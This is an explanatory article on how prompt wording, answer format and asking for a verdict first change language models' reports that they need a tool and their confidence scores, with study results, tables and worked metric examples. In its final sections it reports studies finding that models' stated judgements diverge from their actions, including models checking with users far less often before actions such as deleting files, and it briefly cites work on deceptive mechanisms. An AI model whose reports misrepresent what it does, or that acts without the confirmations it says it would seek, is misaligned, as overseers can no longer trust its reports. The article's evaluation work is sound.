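# How prompt wording and format change language models' reports that they need help

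## What it means for a model to report a knowledge gap

A large language model is a program that generates text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from its training data. It cannot answer some questions alone, such as those about last week's news, an obscure product code, or the square of a forty-digit number. Developers therefore connect models to outside programs such as web search and calculators, and for each question the model either answers alone or uses one of these programs. One way to learn whether a model can distinguish the questions it can answer alone from those that need help is to ask it, but its reply can change with the wording of the question or the required answer format.

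Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models about their own needs in three ways. One of their test requests reads "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about CDA01?" Each prompt shows the model this request and then closes differently:

- The *know* prompt closes with "Do you know the answer to the question?"
- The *help* prompt closes with "Do you need help to answer the question?"
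- The *JSON* prompt mentions that the model can call for help from a tool, and permits only a data record whose single field, `needs_tool`, is true or false. JSON is a plain-text format that other software can read.

If a model has a settled estimate that it cannot describe CDA01, and every prompt draws on that estimate, it should answer "no" to the know prompt, "yes" to the help prompt, and "true" in the JSON field. Comparing the know and help prompts is a useful check because "yes" means opposite things under them. A model that leans towards "yes" whatever the question will tend to claim both that it knows about an item and that it needs help with it.

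### How a tool call works

A model only writes text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Separate software, called the harness, acts on that text. In Wu and colleagues' web-search experiments, the model and the harness interact as follows.

1. The harness places a description of the tool in the prompt: its name, a sentence on what it does, and the input it accepts.
2. The model reads the description together with the user's request. It then either starts an ordinary answer or writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as `web_search` with the query "CDA01".
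3. The harness recognises the call, runs the search and adds up to five results to the conversation, each with a title, a snippet and an address.
4. The model writes its answer with the results in view. For CDA01 they are mostly suppliers' pages for a current transformer, a part used in electricity metering.

So the decision to call comes down to which text the model produces next. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, express it as a probability. The models they study open a tool call with a special token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model emits one at a time), and they weigh that token against the likeliest alternative:

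$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p(\text{tool token})}{p(\text{tool token}) + p(\text{best other token})}$$

If the model always emits its most likely token, it makes a call whenever the probability of doing so is above 0.5. It can do this without first reporting that it needs help. Wu and colleagues compare self-reports and calls from separate conversations, so the model cannot see its own report when it searches or fails to search.

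A model's report that it needs a tool can look much like its decision to use one. Google's Gemma3-27B has no reliable native format for tool calls, so Wu and colleagues have it decide by filling in a record that, like the report, contains a `needs_tool` field. This output counts as a decision only because the prompt describes a particular tool, the model must supply a search query, and a search actually runs.

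### Reported need, true need and the call

*Reported need* is a model's own statement that it cannot answer adequately without help. *True need* is whether the model fails without help, which is measured by removing the tool and grading the answers. A tool call is an event in the harness's log.

True need depends on a standard that the experimenter picks. For open-ended requests, Wu and colleagues have another model split each answer into separate claims and check them on the web. They count the model as needing help if fewer than 90% of its claims are correct. For arithmetic, they count any wrong result as need. Cheng and colleagues use a stricter standard. They run each question ten times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and count a single failure as need. When they raised the number of runs from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool rose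 from 26.2% to 34.7%. True need also varies by model. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% and Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B for 52%.

Any two of these quantities can differ. For example, a model that replies "yes, I know" to a question about a country's capital and then names the wrong city has a true need for help that it didn't report.

The models' calculator calls did not always match their true need. Llama-3.2-3B did not call the calculator on 1,559 of those 4,000 problems even though it could not solve them reliably, while Qwen3-8B called it on 1,526 problems that it had solved in all ten attempts.

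Models' reports of needing help also don't always match their tool calls. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes searches on questions for which it reports no need. They also gave two other models 500 requests to describe a named entity and let them choose whether to search. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never did. If either model reports a need on some of these requests but not on others, some of its reports must conflict with its actions.

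### Early history

Early work on this subject, done before tool-using models were common, came in three strands. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, through an added numerical output rather than in words. They obtained the true values by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. The predictions worked well on the kind of trivia in the training set but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, where the models mostly underrated themselves. P(IK) also changed with context, rising from 18% to 78% for a question about a rodeo hall of fame when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, did not study self-knowledge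 and varied only the layout of ordinary test prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 76 points between layouts, and they recommended that evaluators report a range across formats. In the same month, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, asked models to answer yes or no on whether they needed a tool. Their test has 515 queries that need one and 515 that do not, with the same labels for every model. To get such labels, they discarded queries that only some of the models could solve, which removed the cases where need differs from model to model. Without worked examples, ChatGPT did best, at 75% accuracy, while Llama2-13B answered "yes" on only 6% of the queries that needed a tool. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, but later studies still use MetaTool's yes-or-no format.

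### When new wording is a new question

Experimenters can reword the question that asks the model about itself, put that question before the task, or leave out self-assessment and reword the task. If one of these changes has an effect, that is not evidence that the others do.

Changes to a self-assessment prompt can either keep its meaning or alter the question. Sclar and colleagues' rules for equivalent formats allow only different separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering, and keep the descriptive words fixed to preserve the meaning. Translation is a looser way to preserve meaning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, gives its "Do you know the answer" prompt in English, Chinese and Korean.

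By that standard, the know, help and JSON prompts are not equivalent. A model might not know everything about CDA01 and still be able to write an acceptable paragraph, so "I don't know" and "I don't need help" could both be defensible answers. The JSON prompt also mentions that a tool is available. Mismatched replies to these prompts could therefore be, at least in part, sensible answers to different questions. That explanation does not apply when a reply changes after only the punctuation has changed.

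Small additions to a prompt can also move the boundary. The prompt in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tells the model to answer "Yes" only if it knows the answer and is sure of it, and "No" if it is uncertain. The bare know prompt lets the model decide how to answer when it is unsure. Huang and colleagues ask whether the model needs external tools "to better address the user's query", which is a lower bar than being unable to answer, and they list typical reasons for using a tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, tested the effect of such material on the MetaTool queries. GPT-4-turbo judged 84.4% of them correctly when the prompt contained reasons and five examples, and 61.3% when it contained only the instruction and the query. The longer prompt also gave the model more information, so this large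 difference cannot be attributed to phrasing alone.

Li and colleagues read a model's report from the first token of its answer. They compute a Yes-score, which is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This score comes from inside the model, unlike verbalized confidence, which the model states in its answer. It shows how a slight change in wording can reverse a reply. If one wording gives a score of 0.52 and another 0.48, the most likely reply changes from "Yes" to "No", although the score has hardly changed.

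The required format also creates a risk of scoring errors, because someone has to convert each reply into "need" or "no need". Huang and colleagues searched free-text replies for set phrases, counting "might need to use" as a yes, and judged the remaining replies by hand. One of their printed rules codes a reply that contains "no" and lacks "yes" as a "yes". This is presumably a misprint, but a similar error in the actual scoring would look the same as a change in the model's answer.

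### Lacking an answer and gaining from a tool

"I do not know this" is a claim about the model. "A tool would help" is a claim about the model and the tool together. Wu and colleagues define the utility of a tool on a question *x* as the difference between two scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{with tool}}(x) - s_{\text{alone}}(x)$$

Need limits how much utility help can have, because a model that already scores 1 alone has nothing to gain, but it doesn't guarantee any utility. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell short by itself on 350 of the 500 entity requests, and a search moved its factuality into a higher band on 154 of those, or 44%. It did well alone on the other 150, but a search lowered the band on 48 of them. One of the 48 was "Sky Blue", a colour the model had described without a factual error when unaided.

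The calculator results are worse for Llama-3.2-3B. On word problems with large numbers, it chose the calculator 97% of the time and scored 0.02. It scored 0.14 when Wu and colleagues allowed only its earliest calls, capped at a fifth of the questions. The model needed help with this arithmetic but often failed to use the calculator effectively.

A model that reports a gap and then does not search is not necessarily inconsistent, since the search might turn up nothing useful. It is unclear how much of the observed disagreement this explains. Wu and colleagues treat each tool call as a sign that the model expects a benefit. That assumes too much about a model that calls the tool on every question, because habit or training would produce the same behaviour.

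### Measuring reports and actions

In a hypothetical example of how the measures work, an experimenter asks a model the same 100 questions twice, once with the help prompt and once with a search tool available, and counts the outcomes.

| | Model calls | Model does not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports need** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Reports no need** | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

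The *reported-need rate* is the share of questions on which the model reports need, here 30%. The *call rate* is 40%. *Agreement between report and action* is the share on which the two match, (24 + 54)/100 = 78%, and the *mismatch rate* is the remaining 22%.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the report, or the decision to call, differs between two prompts. The same numbers can illustrate this if the columns now hold replies to the know prompt, with "no, I don't know" in place of a call. The 6 and the 16 are then flips, so the flip rate is 22%. The reported-need rate rises only ten points, from 30% to 40%, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Two prompts can even produce identical rates but different answers on many individual questions, so a study that reports only rates may miss most of the instability. Chance can also produce flips. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5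 at a setting that makes its output partly random, because the API did not offer the deterministic one. A fair flip rate for a model run this way needs a baseline from running the same prompt twice.

Agreement of 78% sounds high. But if reports and calls had nothing to do with each other, rates of 30% and 40% would still make them match on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of questions. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) allows for this. Count a reported need with a call as a true positive (TP), a reported need without a call as a false positive (FP), a call without a reported need as a false negative (FN), and neither as a true negative (TN):

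$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(FN+TN)(TP+FN)(FP+TN)}}$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{24 \cdot 54 - 16 \cdot 6}{\sqrt{30 \cdot 70 \cdot 40 \cdot 60}} = \frac{1200}{2245} \approx 0.53$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a perfect reversal. If the columns show true need instead of calls, the same formula measures how accurate the reports are. Cheng and colleagues use this formula because their labels are imbalanced, and they consider values from 0.3 to 0.5 moderate to good.

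Other common scores are easier to inflate. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" replies that are correct) with recall (the share of cases needing help that get a "yes"). If half the cases in a test need help, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7. With five examples in the prompt, Llama2-7B got 66.9 on MetaTool. It answered "yes" to 99% of the queries that needed a tool, but its overall accuracy was 50.4%, about the same as random guessing.

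MCC also has a limitation, because it is undefined when a model gives the same report on every question. Suppose the invented model reports no need on all 100 questions and still makes its 40 calls. TP and FP are now both zero, so the numerator and the factor TP + FP under the square root are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. A correlation measures whether two things vary together, and this model's reports do not vary. Entering 0 in a results table would hide that, and readers could not tell it from the agreement figure either, which is still 60%. Cheng and colleagues found a real case with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests models for common falsehoods. When asked whether it needed an external tool, the model answered "no" every time. It had failed at least one of its ten unaided attempts on 228 of the questions, so its "no" was correct on 72% of the set, but its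 MCC was undefined.

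## Asking for a confidence score instead of a yes or no

A yes-or-no reply does not show how close the model came to giving the opposite reply, so a reversal caused by a tiny shift in the model's assessment looks the same as one caused by a complete reassessment. Experimenters can instead ask for verbalized confidence, a number the model writes beside its answer. A small change in the assessment should then produce a small change in the number.

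In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) told models to answer a factual question concisely and add a confidence score from 0 (completely uncertain) to 1 (completely certain). Such a score becomes a report of need when someone sets a threshold, for example by counting every answer with a confidence below 0.70 as needing help. The know, help and JSON prompts are slightly different because the model reports its need directly instead of rating a particular answer.

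### How far scores move with the wording

Kale's main experiment used 783 questions about dated facts that the models could have learned in training, such as who ran an organisation in a given year. To check that the scores did not depend on one phrasing, Kale put 100 of these questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two versions. Kale asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer in one version and to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the other, both times between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

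These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. They are high, but the two wordings are very similar, and 23% to 29% of the variation in one set of scores is not explained by the other. With only 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a margin of error from roughly 0.78 to 0.90, so the four results do not show that either model is more consistent across wordings than the other.

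Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, with 11 models and 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. The models answered first and rated their confidence in a second step, so the researchers could reword each request separately. They wrote ten versions of the answer prompt, which differed in phrases such as "give ONLY the answer" and "with minimal words", and seven versions of the confidence prompt. Some confidence prompts changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, or 0 to 10) or the noun ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"). Others replaced the numbers with 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", as a plain list or as lettered options.

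Their measure, robustness, starts from the scores that a model gives on one question under the different prompts. It takes the standard deviation of those scores, which is a measure of their spread, averages it over all questions and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}(c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots, c_{i,M})$$

Here $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence on question *i* under prompt *m*. Average robustness was 0.986 when the answer prompt changed and 0.913 when the confidence prompt changed, so the typical spreads were 0.014 and 0.087.

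Both results look better on this scale than they would on one that ran from 0 to 1. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so robustness cannot fall below 0.5 even if a model alternates between complete certainty and complete uncertainty. For example, on a question about the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave answers with the same meaning under all ten answer prompts, but stated a confidence of 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. A case like this barely changes an average over a thousand questions.

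The answer prompt's smaller effect is unsurprising, because when the model rates its answer, the conversation contains the same question, an equivalent answer and an identical request for confidence. Xia and colleagues also left out any prompt that led to an answer with a different meaning. That removed about 12% of the prompts on TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and 36% on PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. Users of a real system would see those changed answers and their confidence scores.

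Among the confidence prompts, scores agreed better when only the numerical scale or the noun changed than when one prompt asked for a number and the other for a phrase. Some of the disagreement must come from the fixed table that converts phrases to numbers. It turns "Likely" into 0.70, "Very Good Chance" into 0.80 and "Almost Certain" into 0.95, so a model that would write 1 on a numerical scale cannot score above 0.95 in words, and a slight change of phrase can move the score by 0.1. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble than larger ones, especially with the lettered phrases. Smaller models may make more mistakes there because they must pick a phrase and then give the matching letter, but Xia and colleagues did not test that explanation.

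### Separating a new answer from a new score

A new prompt can change the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.60 under one wording and "Canberra" with 0.90 under another. The score has risen by 0.30, but the confidence the model would give each city may be the same under both wordings. A study that compares only the scores can't separate the wording's effect on the answer from its effect on the confidence in a given answer. Kale's check has this problem because each prompt asks for the answer and the score together.

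Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, note that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer too. In their own data, asking for a guess and a probability instead of only a guess changed the answer string on 59.5% of questions, although some of the changes were just alternative spellings. They therefore designed an experiment in which the answer could not change.

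Kim and Kang first had five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer questions from four datasets and state a probability for each answer. They recorded each answer, its stated probability and its grade. Then they measured a second kind of confidence, the token score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer's tokens. Using a mean keeps long answers from being at a disadvantage. Experimenters can compute a token score for any string after any text, even text that didn't produce it. Kim and Kang could therefore compare an answer's token score after the bare question with its score after the full prompt that had produced it.

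The average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt, so a threshold chosen in one context would be useless in the other. The ranking of the answers changed too. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of the stated probabilities, which the experimenters did not change, stayed at 0.702. Stated confidence therefore looks like a better guide to correctness than the token score if the comparison uses the bare question, but a worse one if it uses the full prompt.

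Kim and Kang made the same comparison with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

| Measure | Average gap between stated and token confidence, bare question | Average change in the gap with the full prompt | Combinations in which the better score clearly changed |
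|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.304 | 0.287 | 8 of 20 |
| AUROC | 0.145 | 0.189 | 8 of 20 |

Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding this instruction to the question raised the token score's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.17, depending on the order of the prompt edits. Asking for a probability made little difference or lowered the AUROC slightly.

These results show that a probability taken from inside the model is not a neutral standard for judging the model's stated confidence. They don't show that stated confidence is fragile, because the stated probabilities were held constant. The Yes-score that Li and colleagues used is also a token probability, so it may depend on the surrounding text in the same way, though Kim and Kang did not test it.

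Kim and Kang tested stated confidence in a separate experiment. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model fill in only the probability. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Where the main form differed from the first alternative, the models gave the main form 0.152 more confidence, although both were correct. On the same dataset, the main form got only 0.074 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. When Kim and Kang used the first alternative instead, the wrong answer got 0.019 more. The form of the answer affected confidence more than its correctness did, possibly because the main form was usually what the models would have written themselves.

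Confidence scores also depend on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models to rate their confidence in each option of multiple-choice questions. The option appeared either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion in the user's message. On average, the models gave percentages 18 points higher when the option appeared to be their own. The difference was 27 points on a seven-step verbal scale, which also suggests that words are a less steady format than numbers. Across models, the difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3-30B. A developer who moves a draft answer from the model's turn into a new user message could therefore change many scores without rewording the confidence question.

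### What stays the same inside the model

Different wordings may still use the same internal process. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough for them to trace which parts of the network affect its stated confidence. Before a model writes a number, it gives every possible next token a raw score. The researchers subtracted the average score for low confidences, such as 10 and 20, from the average for high ones, such as 80 and 90. A larger difference means a stronger tendency to state high confidence.

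The researchers selected PopQA questions on which the model was confidently wrong and replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's tendency towards high confidence, and identified the ten model components that contributed most to the reduction. Then they repeated the search with three other confidence prompts.

| Confidence prompt | Average change in the measure | Top-ten components shared with the original |
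|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

The overlap is well above chance. Most of the important components are among the model's 36 feed-forward blocks, and two random selections of ten from 36 would share about three. So the four prompts seem to use many of the same components. But the size of the effect differs by a factor of three, so sharing components evidently does not guarantee similar scores. Some of the range may come from the choice of questions, since another check in the same paper gives −8.50 for the original prompt and the same replacement. The figures are differences in raw scores, not percentage points of stated confidence.

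Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which replacing a wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's confidence, although it ought to have raised it. In these cases, whether the replacement was correct made little difference. The measure changed by −8.50 for the correct answer, −7.71 for a plausible wrong answer and −8.68 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model seems to have lost confidence because the answer was no longer its own, which fits the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

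### How a threshold turns a small shift into many flips

Confidence scores from two prompt wordings can be highly correlated and still lead to different yes-or-no decisions about seeking help. In an invented example, a model rates its answers to ten questions under two wordings, and the second wording lowers every score by 0.15. If the system seeks help when confidence is below 0.70, an answer that scores 0.80 under the first wording leads to a request for help only under the second.

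| Question | First wording | Seeks help | Second wording | Seeks help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | no | 0.80 | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 0.70 | no |
| 4 | 0.82 | no | 0.67 | **yes** |
| 5 | 0.80 | no | 0.65 | **yes** |
| 6 | 0.78 | no | 0.63 | **yes** |
| 7 | 0.75 | no | 0.60 | **yes** |
| 8 | 0.72 | no | 0.57 | **yes** |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes | 0.45 | yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | yes | 0.35 | yes |

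The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the number of requests for help rises from 2 to 7 and the flip rate is 50%. The robustness measure would also give little sign of this change. Each score is 0.075 from its pair's mean, so robustness is 0.925, better than the average Xia and colleagues found for changes to the confidence prompt. Kale reports correlations but not the average score under each wording, so those results could contain a similar shift.

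The number of decisions that change depends on how close the scores are to the threshold. Five of the ten scores start close enough that a drop of 0.15 puts them below it. If every score had been above 0.90 or below 0.50, the same drop would not have changed any decisions.

An experimenter who has the scores can correct the problem by setting a threshold of 0.55 for the second wording, so that the system again seeks help only on questions 9 and 10. Having it seek help on the lowest-scoring fifth of the questions would also work. Plain yes-or-no replies allow neither correction, because they don't show which of the seven requests were marginal. But either correction restores every decision only if the wording moves all the scores by about the same amount. If the wording also changes the order of the scores, which correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 allow, some decisions will still differ at any threshold.

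### When a score is the better instrument

A steady confidence score can still be useless, since a model that writes 0.95 after every answer has a robustness of exactly 1. Some small models come close to doing this. Cacioli (2026) found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that Google's Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57.2% correctly. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, although probes of its internal activations reached 0.62 to 0.84. Across the models Xia and colleagues tested on PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.61.

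The models in Kim and Kang's study stated an average confidence of 0.913 for their correct answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones. If a model asked for help only when its confidence fell below 0.70, a typical wrong answer would not lead to a request. A higher threshold would catch more of the wrong answers, so overconfidence alone need not make the scores useless. The overlap between the scores for correct and wrong answers is harder to fix. An AUROC of 0.702 means that when a wrong answer is compared with a correct one, the wrong answer has the higher confidence about three times in ten (counting ties as half), and changing the threshold can't correct that order.

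Larger commercial models have done better. In Kale's main experiment, ECE without web search was 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With search, it rose to 0.17 and 0.21, even though the two wordings agreed almost as well as before. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence, but the published figures do not fully support this. GPT-5 answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with search, so even a confidence of 1 on every question would have given an ECE of only 0.093. Either some of the scores were too low or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers. A simpler reason to collect scores with search off is that a model's confidence may otherwise reflect what it found rather than what it can do alone.

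Numerical scores work better than a yes or no when the experimenter has graded questions for setting a threshold and can set it under the same prompt that the system will use. They are also better for comparing wordings, as long as the answer stays fixed, because they show whether a new prompt has shifted all the scores or reordered them. Numbers are safer than verbal scales, particularly for small models, but the model has to follow the format. When Kim and Kang asked for whole percentages, Llama-3-8B left out the required label so often that only 26% of its replies were usable. Without graded questions, a score has little advantage over a yes or no, since someone would have to guess the threshold.

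A model asked for a numerical score can also still give what is in effect a yes-or-no answer. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidences that matched how often it had answered each training question correctly in ten attempts. The planned version of the training failed, but in an exploratory run the scores became better at separating correct from incorrect answers on new trivia questions (AUROC rose to 0.774). However, the model now wrote either 5% or 95% for 992 of 1,000 questions, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

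Even a well-calibrated confidence score would only estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, not whether a search would improve it or whether the model would run one.

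## Asking for a verdict before the task

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models act on their own reports by putting the report and the task in one conversation. The models first gave a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether they needed a tool, and then worked on the question with the tool available. They usually acted as their verdicts implied. But asking for the verdict also changed whether they called the tool on 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset.

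### Tool use without a prior question

Cheng and colleagues first measured what the models did without being asked for a verdict. They gave two Qwen3 models and two Llama models, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters, a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 TruthfulQA questions. The arithmetic ranged from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and sums of up to 39 terms. True need again meant that a model failed at least one of ten unaided attempts. A mismatch meant that the model either called a tool without true need or failed to call one when it had true need.

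| Model and dataset | Calls | Calls with true need | True need but no call | Mismatch with need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 1,964 | 438 | 140 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 734 | 253 | 581 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 754 | 419 | 1,204 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 1,126 | 526 | 1,559 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 177 | 69 | 146 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 292 | 103 | 153 | 41.8% |
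| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 220 | 98 | 130 | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 162 | 58 | 164 | 32.8% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-4B had the lowest mismatch rate (26.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B the highest (54.0%). On TruthfulQA, the rates ranged more narrowly, from 30.8% to 41.8%. The mismatches included both overuse and underuse of tools, even within one model. Qwen3-8B made far too many calculator calls but missed more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones.

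A low mismatch rate can also be misleading. In every row except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, fewer than half of the calls were on questions with a true need, so the model would have had a lower mismatch rate if it had never called the tool. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic rate, for example, would have fallen from 41.7% to about 14% with no calculator calls.

### The ask-first experiment

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues ran the same questions again in two stages:

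1. The model sees a question, with an instruction to decide "whether it is necessary to invoke an external tool" and to reply only "yes" or "no".
2. The model gives its verdict, which stays in the conversation.
3. A second instruction reads "Now answer the original user request." The model either answers directly or calls the tool.

They then compared the verdict with true need, the verdict with the action that followed it, and that action with what the model had done under the ordinary prompt. The last comparison gives a flip rate. The table also includes the MCC between ordinary calls and true need, which they do not report but which can be calculated from the counts above.

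| Model and dataset | MCC, verdict and need | MCC, ordinary calls and need | Verdict and action differ | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 0.20 | 0.22 | 2.12% | 49.27% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.16 | 3.85% | 29.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.07 | 0.15 | 5.42% | 18.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 0.23 | −0.07 | 19.62% | 29.18% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.05 | 0.15 | 13.34% | 20.93% |
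| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.19 | 0.06 | 36.35% | 34.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | undefined | 0.23 | 0.00% | 26.93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | −0.04 | 0.10 | 9.67% | 27.05% |

The verdicts were poor guides to true need, and Cheng and colleagues found them substantially worse than probes of the models' activations. The verdicts did better than the models' ordinary calls in three rows and worse in four, and the remaining row allows no comparison.

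The flip rates are large, but they don't show whether a model made more calls or fewer. Qwen3-8B changed its decision on almost half of the arithmetic problems, and the published figures are consistent with either a large fall or a large rise in its calculator use. The figures do show the direction of the change for one model on one dataset.

### Llama-3.1-8B stops searching

Llama-3.1-8B made no searches after saying "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Under the ordinary prompt, it had searched on 220 of the 817 questions (26.93%). This matches the flip rate in the table because every flip was from searching to not searching. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published tables.

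| Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA | Ordinary prompt | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Search, true need | 98 | 0 |
| Search, no true need | 122 | 0 |
| No search, true need | 130 | 228 |
| No search, no true need | 467 | 589 |
| **Mismatches with need** | **252 (30.8%)** | **228 (27.9%)** |

The model made 98 fewer searches on questions it could not answer reliably, but its mismatch rate still improved because it also made 122 fewer unnecessary searches. An evaluator who looked only at the mismatch rate would conclude that asking for a verdict first had helped.

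Ordinarily, the model's choice of when to search gave some indication of what it knew. It had a true need on 45% of the questions it searched and on 22% of those it did not. After giving a verdict, it treated all 817 questions alike, so its choice no longer indicated what it knew.

The improvement is also small enough that a different definition of need could erase it. If 12 of the 122 unnecessary searches counted as necessary, the two mismatch totals would be equal. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of unaided attempts from 10 to 15, the share of questions with a true need rose from 27.9% to 32.6% for this model, an increase of about 38 questions. They don't report how many of those questions the model had searched.

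Some of the 98 lost searches might not have helped the model answer correctly, especially because the dataset is built around falsehoods that many people believe.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of self-knowledge

Cheng and colleagues expected the verdicts and actions to agree. They argue that once the "yes" or "no" is part of the text the model is continuing, the model is more likely to stay consistent with it. If so, the verdict helps produce the action, and a match between the two is weak evidence that the model judged its abilities correctly, or judged them at all.

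If a model chose each verdict by tossing a coin and then always acted on it, its verdicts and actions would agree on 100% of questions, but the MCC between its verdicts and true need would be about zero. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this on TruthfulQA, though it always answers "no" instead of choosing at random.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar effect in a game where a model is supposed to have made a secret choice among ten possibilities. Before any choice appeared in the text, the model's answers varied across the ten. After it named one, its later answers matched it in about 99% of continuations. This consistency began only once the choice was in the text, so it could not show that the model had made that choice earlier.

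Tool calls differ from this game because a model may already lean towards calling the tool or answering directly when it reads the question, and its verdict could reflect that. Comparing the verdict with what the model does when nobody asks for one would test this. Cheng and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the result can be bounded from their figures. Qwen3-8B's verdicts on arithmetic differed from its later actions on 2.12% of problems, and those actions differed from its ordinary ones on 49.27%. The verdicts must therefore have differed from the ordinary actions on between 47.15% (49.27 − 2.12) and 51.39% (49.27 + 2.12) of problems.

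Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched its calculator decisions within the conversation on 98% of problems, but matched its ordinary decisions on only about half. Verdicts unrelated to its behaviour would also have matched about half the time, because the model ordinarily called the calculator on 49% of the problems. An evaluator with only the two-stage results would think that the model's reports predicted its tool use very well.

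Other studies collected judgements and actions in separate conversations and found much lower agreement between them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models check with the user before actions such as deleting a file. Ten models judged a proposed action in one run and carried out the same task with simulated tools in another. Every model asked the user less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) tested how models decide whether to rely on a stored memory. The stated decision matched the chosen tool in at most 57.1% of cases.

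Neither result isolates the effect of a shared conversation. Pochampally's models saw the proposed action when judging but not when acting, and the two prompts in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* also differed. Both studies concern decisions other than whether the model can answer a question. Still, they suggest that a model that can't see its earlier verdict won't necessarily act in close agreement with it.

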